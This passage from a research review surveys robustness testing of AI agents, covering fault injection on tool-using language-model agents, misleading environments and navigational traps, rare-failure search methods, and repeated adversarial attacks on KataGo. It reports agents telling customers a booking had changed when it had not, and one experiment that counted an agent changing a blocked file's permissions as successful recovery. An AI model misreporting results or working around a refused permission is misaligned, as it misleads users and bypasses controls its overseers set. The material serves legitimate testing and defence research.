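The agents were much better at resisting planted commands than at noticing old data. In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. The researchers wrote these data scenarios themselves, so the pass rate doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes in real use. The finding is consistent with RetryRealistic, where a plausible result also did more damage than an error message.

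Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate on scenarios with timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten. Retrying worked because the fault affected only a single call, and it would not help during a lasting outage. When the data was outdated, no combination of fixes got the agent to succeed in more than about four of ten scenarios.

The two test environments score responses to a refused permission differently. AgentCheck counts any workaround as a failure. When one RetryRealistic experiment let agents change the permissions of a blocked file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers for that fault rose from 10% to 82%. Kaynar and colleagues count changing the permissions as successful recovery. Whether it would be welcome in practice depends on why the file was blocked, and the error message usually doesn't give the reason.

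### What a fault-injection test can prove

An agent that repeats a tool's false result may have ignored evidence against it or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests often fail to distinguish these cases. In one tool fault from the paper, a customer asks for a different flight, and the booking tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. One agent may look it up and still tell the customer that the flight has changed, while another may tell the customer before looking it up. An ordinary test would record the same failure for both.

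To claim that an agent relied on a false result despite contrary evidence, a tester has to show that

*T*_E < *T*_S

where *T*_E is the step at which sufficient contrary evidence reaches the agent and *T*_S is the step at which the agent first uses the disputed fact. The evidence must be strong enough to refute the false result using only what the agent knows. He and colleagues accepted a test case only if they could demonstrate a permitted sequence of actions that would have revealed the evidence in time. They then examined each run to see whether the agent had taken that opportunity.

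In the main analysis of the unchanged reservation, agents repeated the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. They received contrary evidence before first using the message in only 17 of those runs, received it afterward in 27, and never received it in 57. The test therefore gives good evidence that the agents often failed to check, but much less evidence that they disregarded what they had seen.

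The models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs but still repeated the false message in one. DeepSeek-V4 Pro never looked it up in 30 runs and repeated the message in all of them. Checking also depended on the tool's design. Removing a cue that prompted agents to look again raised the number of runs with a false claim from 76 to all 115.

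Agents can also miss a fault when the evidence for it is in the same record. He et al. changed the return date of some round trips to before the outbound date, which they left unchanged. Agents accepted the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

A later correction doesn't necessarily undo the damage. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after telling the customer that the flight had changed. By the end of 26 of those runs, it no longer stood by that claim, but the experiment did not measure whether it repaired the consequences.

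### State that changes between a check and an action

An agent can fail even when every tool works and every result is correct when the agent receives it. The agent reads some information, such as a price or a free slot in a calendar, and acts on it a few steps later, when it may no longer be true. Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in language-model agents, and its definition covers changes caused by either an adversary or an unrelated process. Its benchmark contains tasks with at least two linked tool calls. People labeled a task as vulnerable if a later call relied on information that could have changed since the earlier one.

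A change of state between an agent's check and its action is the tool failure most like the attacks on game programs. An adversary could exploit it without falsifying anything, by making an ordinary, permitted change at an inconvenient moment. Language-model agents may be particularly exposed because they often take seconds or minutes between steps, whereas ordinary software may take milliseconds. The agent can reduce the risk by checking again immediately before it acts, but a short gap remains unless the tool can reject an action whose conditions have changed.

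*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only two papers on this problem. One is *Mind the Gap*. The other found the weakness in ten open-source browser agents, which can act on a page that has changed since they decided what to do.

### False information and navigational traps

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment with a hostile environment. The adversary controls what some tools return but cannot see or change the agent's instructions or weights. It has more power than in most of the attacks described earlier because it can make the agent's observations inaccurate. Unlike attacks that plant instructions, these attacks give the agent no commands.

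The study distinguishes false information, which changes what an agent believes, from navigational traps, which waste its effort on links that go in circles or end nowhere. A trap can work whether or not the agent believes what it reads there. In the false-information test, agents judged claims using ten retrieved passages, some of them false. In the trap test, they followed references through a network of real scientific papers to which the researchers had added fake ones. The agents could make up to ten tool calls per task.

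For tasks with false passages, the researchers counted wrong verdicts as a share of definite verdicts, so an agent that declined to judge did not count as misled. The table shows this share when five of the ten passages were false, and how often the agents entered a trap. The last five models are newer, and each faced only about 100 tasks of each kind.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered a trap |
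|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama-3-70B is missing from the table because it properly used its tools in only eight of 450 runs of the navigation test. It entered a trap in seven of those eight, so its low trap rate across all runs (5.6%) is not evidence of resistance.

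The newer models resisted false information better on average than the older ones but entered traps about as often. Some newer models got out sooner. After entering a trap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 spent about 19% of their steps on fake papers, compared with 43% to 73% for the older models in the table.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one kind of attack does not predict resistance to the other. They trained a statistical model on features of a run, such as wording or the pattern of tool calls, to predict whether one kind of attack would succeed, then tested it on the other kind. Given one successful and one failed attack, the model identified the successful one 55% of the time when trained on one kind and 58% when trained on the other. Guessing would give 50%.

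This is good evidence that the warning signs differ, but it doesn't settle whether the same agents tend to resist both attacks. The agents' rates suggest that they do to some extent. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both measures and Qwen2.5-72B did worst. Among the newer models, the two that resisted false information best also entered the fewest traps. But nine models are too few to establish a pattern, and several come from the same companies. Good results on one test also don't guarantee good results on the other, since even Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered most of the traps.

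### Mostly accidents, few attackers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidents. RetryRealistic, SSCBench and the study by Woo and colleagues simulate ordinary failures, and Iannillo and colleagues explicitly exclude intelligent attackers. AgentCheck's security scenarios mostly involve planted commands or poisoned tool descriptions. Zhan and colleagues studied an adversary that builds a misleading environment, but their navigation tests cover only networks of scientific papers, and they ran all their attacks on a closed local network.

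Tests of accidental faults can show what an agent does after a fault, but an attacker might be able to cause a rare fault deliberately, as the San Francisco protesters did with traffic cones. None of the fault-injection experiments measured how easily an outsider could cause such a fault in a tool in real use.

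## Searching for rare failures systematically

Fault injection only tests faults that someone has thought of. A tester can find others by running the agent in many ordinary situations, but rare failures take a long time to appear this way. Researchers have developed several faster methods, mostly for agents in simulators.

### What a clean test record proves

The formula for how often training misses a rare situation also applies to tests. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent test, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

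*p* < 3/*n*

An agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail up to 0.3% of the time. After 100,000 clean tests, that limit drops to 0.003%. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day at the first rate and 30 times at the second.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that decides a single crash by its driverless car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million good miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash.

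The bound also assumes that future situations will resemble the tests. The toy agent from the beginning loses one ordinary game in 10,000, so it has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 ordinary games without a loss. If it does, the tester would correctly conclude that it loses fewer than 0.3% of ordinary games, but an opponent who knew the move-80 clause would still beat it every time.

### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

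Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agents, one that drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall, and one that controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so testing the agent would take longer than training it.

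Their faster method uses a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the start state, which is the shape of the track or the pose of the body. The finished agent fails too seldom to provide enough examples for training this predictor. But the agent failed much more often earlier in its own training, and those records already exist. The researchers trained the predictor on them, and also gave it the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The search then repeats two steps until the agent fails:

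1. Draw many start states at random (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and choose the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
2. Run the agent from that state.

In the median case, the search found a failure of the driving agent in about five episodes, while random testing needed 198 times as many. For the humanoid, the search took 33 episodes, and random testing needed 3,100 times as many. The search saved less time than these ratios suggest because the predictor also has to be trained. With training included, it was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it took an hour and a quarter instead of about three days.

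The predictor needs to rank start states by danger, but its estimates of the failure rate can be wrong. If it overestimates the danger of every start state by a factor of 50, the search doesn't change. The method still depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same places as its weaker versions. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) objects that this reliance on old training data limits the search for new kinds of failure. KataGo's history supports the objection. At one stage of the attack on large groups, an early network lost less often than later ones because it defended more, so a predictor trained on its games might have rated positions that were dangerous for the later networks as fairly safe.

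A simpler method is to rerun the start states that led to failures during training, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all the old start states but still failed from others.

### Estimating the failure rate from selected tests

A search that picks dangerous start states sees far more failures than ordinary use would produce. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, the method *FIRE* used in training. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the estimate after *N* tests is

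estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × (sum of *w*(*x*) over the tests that failed)

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests.

Suppose a car meets an icy road on one trip in 1,000, crashes on 10% of icy trips and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary test trips would probably include no crashes. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 trips icy, the car will crash about 50 times. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

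This estimate is typically off by about 14% of the true rate. By Corso and colleagues' formula, random testing would need about 526,000 ordinary trips to be as accurate. For a failure rate of one in a billion, they calculate that random testing would need 100 billion runs to reduce the error to 10%.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester undersamples some of the situations in which the agent fails. Suppose the car also crashes in fog, and the tester has made fog 100 times rarer than it is on real roads. Each crash in fog would count 100 times, but most sets of tests would contain none. The estimate would usually be too low, and the tester would have no way of knowing.

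Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing start states at random and accepting each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A state with a 4% predicted chance of failure is accepted 20% of the time, and one with a 1% chance is accepted 10% of the time, so the tests favor dangerous states but still include many others. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 random ones for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate has to account for all the ways the agent can fail.

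The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. With the predictor, a tester could pick a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a mistake.

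In many environments, the danger comes from events during the run. Corso and colleagues therefore train a policy to choose these events so that failures become more common. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its events. If gusts of wind have a natural probability of 0.1 per step and the test policy produces them in half of the steps, each gust multiplies the weight by 0.2 and each calm step multiplies it by 1.8.

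As with *FIRE*, the result holds only for failures that happen by chance, not for ones that an adversary can cause at will.

### Looking for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* also lets a program choose what happens to the agent, but it aims to find the most likely way for the agent to fail. The program's score depends on whether the agent fails and on the probability of the events that led to the failure.

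Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates, turns back and then speeds up, and each of these has a probability of 0.1. The car also hits the pedestrian if its camera goes blank for a second, which has a probability of 0.0001. The first failure needs three unusual events, but it is ten times as likely as the second (0.001 versus 0.0001), so the program should report the first.

This is useful for deciding which accidents to prevent first. But Corso and colleagues point out that such a search may settle on one kind of failure and miss the others. When they tested a controller that has to keep a simulated pendulum upright, adaptive stress testing concentrated on one way of falling. Ranking failures by natural probability can also mislead a tester who is worried about attacks. A traffic cone on the hood of a robotaxi would rank very low, although the protesters in San Francisco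 could put one there whenever they liked.

### A map of failures in simulated football

A search that returns the same failure a hundred times reveals only one weakness. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that forces the search to spread out. They tested it on TiZero, a program that trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football and was the strongest available for that game.

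A start state here is the position of the ball and of 20 players (the game itself controls the goalkeepers). MADRID divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It also has 51 reference policies to compare with TiZero: 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple programs that come with the game. For each combination of a cell and a reference policy, it stores the worst situation for TiZero found so far. After filling some of the cells with random situations, it repeats these steps:

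1. Pick a stored situation and move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from there, and let TiZero play against itself from the same position.
3. Estimate TiZero's *regret*, which is how much better another policy would have done in its place.
4. Store the new situation under the cell where the ball now is, if that cell is empty or holds a situation with lower regret.

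Each match ends with the first goal or after 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. The side under comparison gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal. The estimate, averaged over four repetitions, is

estimated regret = (reference policy's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

If the reference policy scores in three of four matches and the fourth has no goal, its average is 0.75. If TiZero, playing from the same side, concedes one goal in four matches and there are no other goals, its average is −0.25, and the estimated regret is 1. The true regret would compare TiZero with the best possible policy, which nobody has. No reference policy can outperform that one, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from chance variation in the match results.

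When play started from random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than all 51 reference policies. But in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% the weaker policy scored against it within the 128 steps. Making small changes to stored situations was important, since a version of the search that always drew new random positions kept up at first but then fell behind.

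The search selected these situations because TiZero did badly in them, so the percentages don't measure how often it errs in a normal match. Some of the regret estimates are probably also too high, because chance has a large effect with only four repetitions, and a situation whose estimate is high by chance stays in the grid.

One failure involved the offside rule. Roughly, a player in the opponent's half may not receive a pass while closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policies kept the ball, ran toward the goal and scored.

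The offside rule was in force throughout, and Samvelyan and colleagues take the failures as a sign that TiZero did not understand it well. TiZero may have had little practice with positions where offside decides the outcome, but the study does not measure this or count the offside failures. The reference policies may also have avoided the pass for another reason, such as a tendency to run with the ball.

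MADRID can place the players anywhere, but an opponent in a real match cannot, so a position with high regret is useful to an adversary only if there is a way to reach it. Some failures seem easier to exploit than others. TiZero's players always sprint, and they often failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. An opponent could try that in any match, but would find it harder to bring about the odd positions in which TiZero shot into its own goal.

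### Fuzzing and the dispute over coverage

*MDPFuzz* applies fuzzing to start states. Earlier fuzzers for neural networks often looked for inconsistent outputs, but an agent can recover from a single strange decision. Pang and colleagues forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen video frames. Forcing the steering in one frame out of 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and forcing it in half of the frames caused a collision in only 11.5% of runs. *MDPFuzz* therefore counts only serious outcomes, such as a collision or a fall.

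MDPFuzz keeps a pool of start states. It measures the *sensitivity* of each one by changing it slightly and comparing the agent's total reward before and after:

sensitivity = |change in total reward| / (size of the change to the start state)

The program then picks a start state, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, changes it at random and runs the agent. If the agent crashes, the program records the start state as a failure. Otherwise it adds the new start state to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before, or if the run went through an unfamiliar series of states. The second condition is the *coverage guidance*. To judge whether a run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, ..., *s*_M is unfamiliar, the program estimates

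density = *p*(*s*₀) × [*p*(*s*₀, *s*₁)/*p*(*s*₀)] × ... × [*p*(*s*_(M−1), *s*_M)/*p*(*s*_(M−1))]

where each *p* measures how common a state, or a pair of consecutive states, has been in earlier runs. A low density means that the run was unusual. Pang and colleagues tested five agents for 12 hours each and found 598 runs that ended in a crash, more than 80 for every agent.

They also reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage guidance than without it. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the published code. For instance, in a task where several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the pool contained the final states of earlier runs instead of their start states. The code included a version without coverage guidance for only one task, and that version still calculated coverage, then ignored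 the result. If the original comparison worked the same way, it left out the time that dropping coverage would have saved.

After fixing the bugs, Mazouni and colleagues gave both versions the same amount of time on four tasks. The version without coverage guidance found more failures on every task except the driving simulator CARLA. They then rewrote the method from scratch, following the published description, and ran both versions on seven tasks. The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA. Speed cannot explain this result, because each version ran the same number of tests. Changing the settings of the coverage measure did not help.

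Each version was run only three times on CARLA, so coverage guidance might still be useful there. Apart from that, the results are good evidence against coverage guidance. The evidence for the rest of the method is better, since both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on the other.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving in CARLA. CureFuzz rewards novel situations, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that look too much like earlier ones. QDFuzz, like MADRID, searches for varied failures, and G-Model uses a generative model to propose unusual start states. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes each method found in 12 hours.

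| Method | Hill climbing | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |

MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks. Kang and colleagues chose an updated version of it because of the replication study, but they did not compare it with and without coverage guidance. Their result therefore supports MDPFuzz as a quick and simple fuzzer but does not weaken the case against its coverage measure.

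The choice of version may also explain a conflict with *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025), which used MDPFuzz and CureFuzz as comparisons. In its tests on the walking task, CureFuzz found 658 distinct failures and MDPFuzz found only 126. The paper used publicly available code, probably the original MDPFuzz, though it also defined distinct failures differently.

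Random testing came second on the first two tasks, partly because it is fast. On hill climbing it ran about 627,000 tests in 12 hours, seven times as many as CureFuzz. The failures were also fairly common. The three agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests, whereas the humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The comparison therefore shows little about how well these methods would find very rare failures.

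A high count can also consist mostly of similar crashes. When Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes in CARLA by how the car behaved, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. The start states that led to crashes also barely overlapped between methods, which is a good reason to use more than one. MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA is uncertain, because its results varied between runs by more than half of their average.

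### Could any policy have succeeded?

A failure shows a weakness in the agent only if some other policy could have succeeded from the same start state. If a random change puts a car one meter from a wall and heading toward it at full speed, the car will crash whatever the agent does. Pang and colleagues require every start state to be solvable by a perfect agent. They try to ensure this by keeping the changes within permitted limits and using the checks that some simulators provide.

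Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start state. In random tests, these second policies never failed on the two simpler tasks and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA, where no better policies were available.

This check is cautious, since one policy's success proves that success was possible, but it discards every failure that both policies share, and those can be the most important ones. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged large rings of stones, so a tester using one to check another might have discarded the positions that exposed the weakness.

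AIProbe, a method by Mehta and colleagues, uses a planner instead. AIProbe generates 10,000 varied tasks, each with a start state and a goal, and the planner searches for a series of actions that leads from one to the other. The planner does not have the rules of the environment, but it can try actions in the simulator, observe the results and return to earlier states. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If a complete search finds no solution, the task is impossible.

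The share of failures caused by impossible tasks varies widely between environments. In one environment, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The standard agent failed about 6,800 of the 10,000 tasks, but all of those were impossible. In the task with landmarks, about 98 failures were avoidable and about 48 tasks were impossible.

Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 tasks that the agent would probably fail. In the lava environment, the agent failed 8,793 of them. Most of the failed tasks were probably impossible too, since the agent had not failed any solvable tasks in the other set.

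The planner can detect a failure that every existing policy shares, but it works only in fairly small and predictable environments. In the game Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. It could not handle the two-legged walker at all, because the same actions did not always have the same result in that simulator. The agent failed nearly 7,900 walking tasks, and AIProbe could not determine how many were possible.

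A planner may also be unfair to the agent when some information is hidden. In poker, a planner that could replay the same deal would soon learn when to fold and when to go all in, but no player could know this from the visible cards. A second policy that sees only what the agent sees avoids this problem. MADRID's reference policies also avoid it, and when they reliably outscore TiZero, they show that a better result was possible.

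Both checks also depend on where the test begins. Once the adversary in the Go attacks is certain to capture a ring of stones, no policy can save the ring. A test that starts from that position would show that the task is impossible, although KataGo could have saved the ring a few moves earlier.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester controls | How the tester judges a run | Other requirements |
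|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | Failure or not | Very many runs |
| Learned failure search | Start state | Failure or not | Records of failures by weaker versions |
| Importance sampling | Start state or later events | Failure or not | Probabilities of situations in ordinary use |
| Adaptive stress testing | Events during the run | Failure or not | Probabilities of those events |
| MADRID | Start state | Score | Other policies for comparison |
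| MDPFuzz | Start state | Failure or not, and total reward | A check that start states are solvable |
| AIProbe | Start state and goal | Goal reached or not | A simulator that always gives the same result |

In practice, all of these methods need a simulator, because they run the agent hundreds or thousands of times and make it fail on purpose. A detailed simulator can be slow. In 12 hours, Kang and colleagues could run only about 2,000 tests per method in CARLA.

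The tester also has to be able to return to a chosen state, to confirm a failure and to try small changes to that state. This is difficult even in some simulators. Mazouni and colleagues note that the driving simulator CARLA randomly chooses where other cars turn at intersections and that testers cannot fully control this, so a start state that causes a crash once may not do so again. A tester of a language-model agent can restore a copy of a database between runs, but cannot take back an email or a payment sent to a real person.

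An automatic test for failure is easy to write for a collision or a lost game. It is much harder to write for a customer-service agent, because the test has to decide whether a refund followed the written policy. A search that runs thousands of conversations will also find any mistakes in the test and report them as failures of the agent.

Finally, a simulator contains only the rules and objects that its developers put into it. If it has no way to place an object on a car's hood, searching it cannot reveal how the car reacts when someone puts a traffic cone there.

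## Repairs and how far they hold

Developers can train an agent on examples of a known weakness. This usually stops the attack that exposed the weakness, but it has worked much less well against new attacks of the same type. Most of the evidence comes from KataGo, because researchers attacked it again after each repair.

### Starting training games from ring positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. He chose the positions by hand from games that Wang and colleagues had provided. He also spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. Without these, the network might have wrongly learned that every ring is weak.

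The ring adversary won all 50 test games against the last KataGo network from before this change, when that network used 200 visits per move. Against a network from May 2023, it won 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the published example the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new version was also more specialized. Its win rate against the network it had originally beaten fell from 97% to 56%.

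KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that the network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. This fits how KataGo learns. Search can find a capture that is only a few moves away, and the network learns from the result. Once the network judges those positions correctly, search can use its judgments from slightly earlier positions, and the network gradually learns to judge those too. Until it can judge early enough positions, an opponent can still win by making the capture inevitable sooner.

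Wu kept adding positions, including some that online players had found, until a few tenths of a percent of the games began from them. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The stones inside its rings almost always had the same shape, which suggests that fewer variants of the attack still worked. Wu added positions from this adversary's games in February 2024, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the network released that May.

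Another adversary then beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using larger, oblong rings. Its training started from the adversary that had won 47% of games against the network of May 2023 and took only 293 more GPU-days. Including the earlier training it built on, it used about 9% as much computation as the KataGo network.

A lack of rings in the training data therefore cannot fully explain the weakness, because this network lost even after 17 months of training that included them. A network of this type can judge at least some rings, since this one learned to handle those it had practiced.

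### Nine rounds of attack and defense

A few tenths of a percent may have been too little practice. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a version of KataGo that played 18% of its training games against an adversary and the rest against itself. They began with a KataGo network from June 2022 and the original ring adversary, then went through nine rounds of two steps:

1. Train KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising.
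2. Train the adversary against the new KataGo until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them.

The ninth adversary trained against the final KataGo, which had no chance to adapt to it. The adversary won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 512 visits in training. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the final KataGo.

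The researchers also trained two adversaries outside the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings, but it still ended up attacking rings. It won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The other adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

These two results suggest that the training helped when KataGo searched enough, but the adversaries' own training may just have stalled. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust until the ninth adversary beat them all. An adversary's progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

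The experiment makes it unlikely that KataGo remained weak only because it had seen too few ring attacks, or because Wu had picked the wrong examples. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not this general defense.

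The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of games to the network it had started from. The games against adversaries may be only part of the reason, because the researchers had also simplified KataGo's self-play, for example by using one set of rules and no handicap games.

### A different kind of network

Tseng and colleagues built their vision-transformer program to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused its trouble with rings. They trained the program from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it plays at the level of the top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

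The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, although it plays like a human novice. After about 400 GPU-days of additional training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution. But the transformer program shared other features with KataGo, including self-play, the board information it received and the final layers of its network. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another type of network would judge rings correctly.

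### Would more examples be enough?

Tseng and colleagues see some hope in how little compute KataGo needed to learn to resist each known attack. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If researchers could produce new attacks with less compute, KataGo could train against many more of them, and eventually there might be no working attacks left.

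At first, attacks also seemed to be requiring more compute. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that their adversary would need about 10,000 GPU-days of extra training to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 network.

The trend did not last, since the 2024 adversary reached 75% against a more thoroughly repaired network after only 293 extra GPU-days. The compute needed for an attack also did not rise steadily over the nine rounds. It was 238 GPU-days in the first round, 1,195 in the fourth and 308 in the eighth, although the researchers cut some rounds short.

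The less hopeful view is that there are too many variants to cover, because rings can differ in any combination of size, position, liberties and the stones inside them. An adversary needs only one variant that KataGo misjudges. The results so far fit this view better, but nine rounds are too few to show that several hundred would also fail.

It is uncertain how well KataGo's 2026 networks handle rings. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger networks that the project began releasing in May 2024. Training continued in 2025, according to KataGo's training site, and the project added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, according to its release notes. Switching to transformers alone probably would not fix the problem, since the transformer program also did poorly against rings.

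### More varied opponents and situations

All these repairs except the transformer relied on known attacks. Developers can also vary training, hoping to expose the agent's weak spots before an adversary finds them.

One repair is to train an agent against a population of different opponents. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the simulated runner from 2019 only against the blocker that lay on the ground, it learned to beat that blocker but lost the ability to beat a normal one. Training against both solved this problem, but a newly trained adversary could still beat the runner.

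Other methods also vary the situation, such as the layout of a maze or a racetrack. A program that looked only for layouts where the agent fails would tend to produce impossible ones. It can avoid this by looking for layouts with high regret, meaning that another policy would do much better there. A maze with no exit has zero regret because every policy fails in it. Ideally, training would find the policy whose largest regret over all situations is as small as possible. Under this goal, a single rare situation can determine how good a policy is.

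PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates regret by training two agents and a program that designs levels for them. The designer's reward is the estimated regret, which is the second agent's score minus the first's. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the first 0.2, the designer gets 0.7, and if both score zero, it gets nothing. The designer is therefore rewarded for building levels that are solvable but that the first agent has not mastered. ACCEL, a later method, stores levels with high regret and makes small changes to them, much as MADRID does when it searches for failures in simulated football.

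MAESTRO extends the idea to games between two players. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, explains that it keeps a population of opponents and a separate store of high-regret levels for each one. This matters because the worst combination may not contain the opponent that is hardest on average. In this invented example, the numbers are the agent's regret:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Average |
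|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Opponent A and Track 2 have the highest average regret, but the regret when they are paired is only 0.5. The agent most needs to practice against Opponent B on Track 2.

Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and in car racing, on levels that the agents had not trained on, including Formula 1 tracks. The opponents were agents trained with other methods, and some had specialized in the level being played. He reports that MAESTRO makes agents more robust. But the opponents had learned to play the game well rather than to beat a frozen copy of the agent, so the tests do not show how these agents would do against adversaries like those that beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with populations might make Go programs more robust, though it would take more computation, but they did not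 try it.

### Retraining on failures found by fuzzing

Kang and colleagues tested whether they could repair an agent using failures found by fuzzers. They ran this test only on the two-legged walker, because the hill-climbing task was too simple and retraining the driving agent would have taken over a month.

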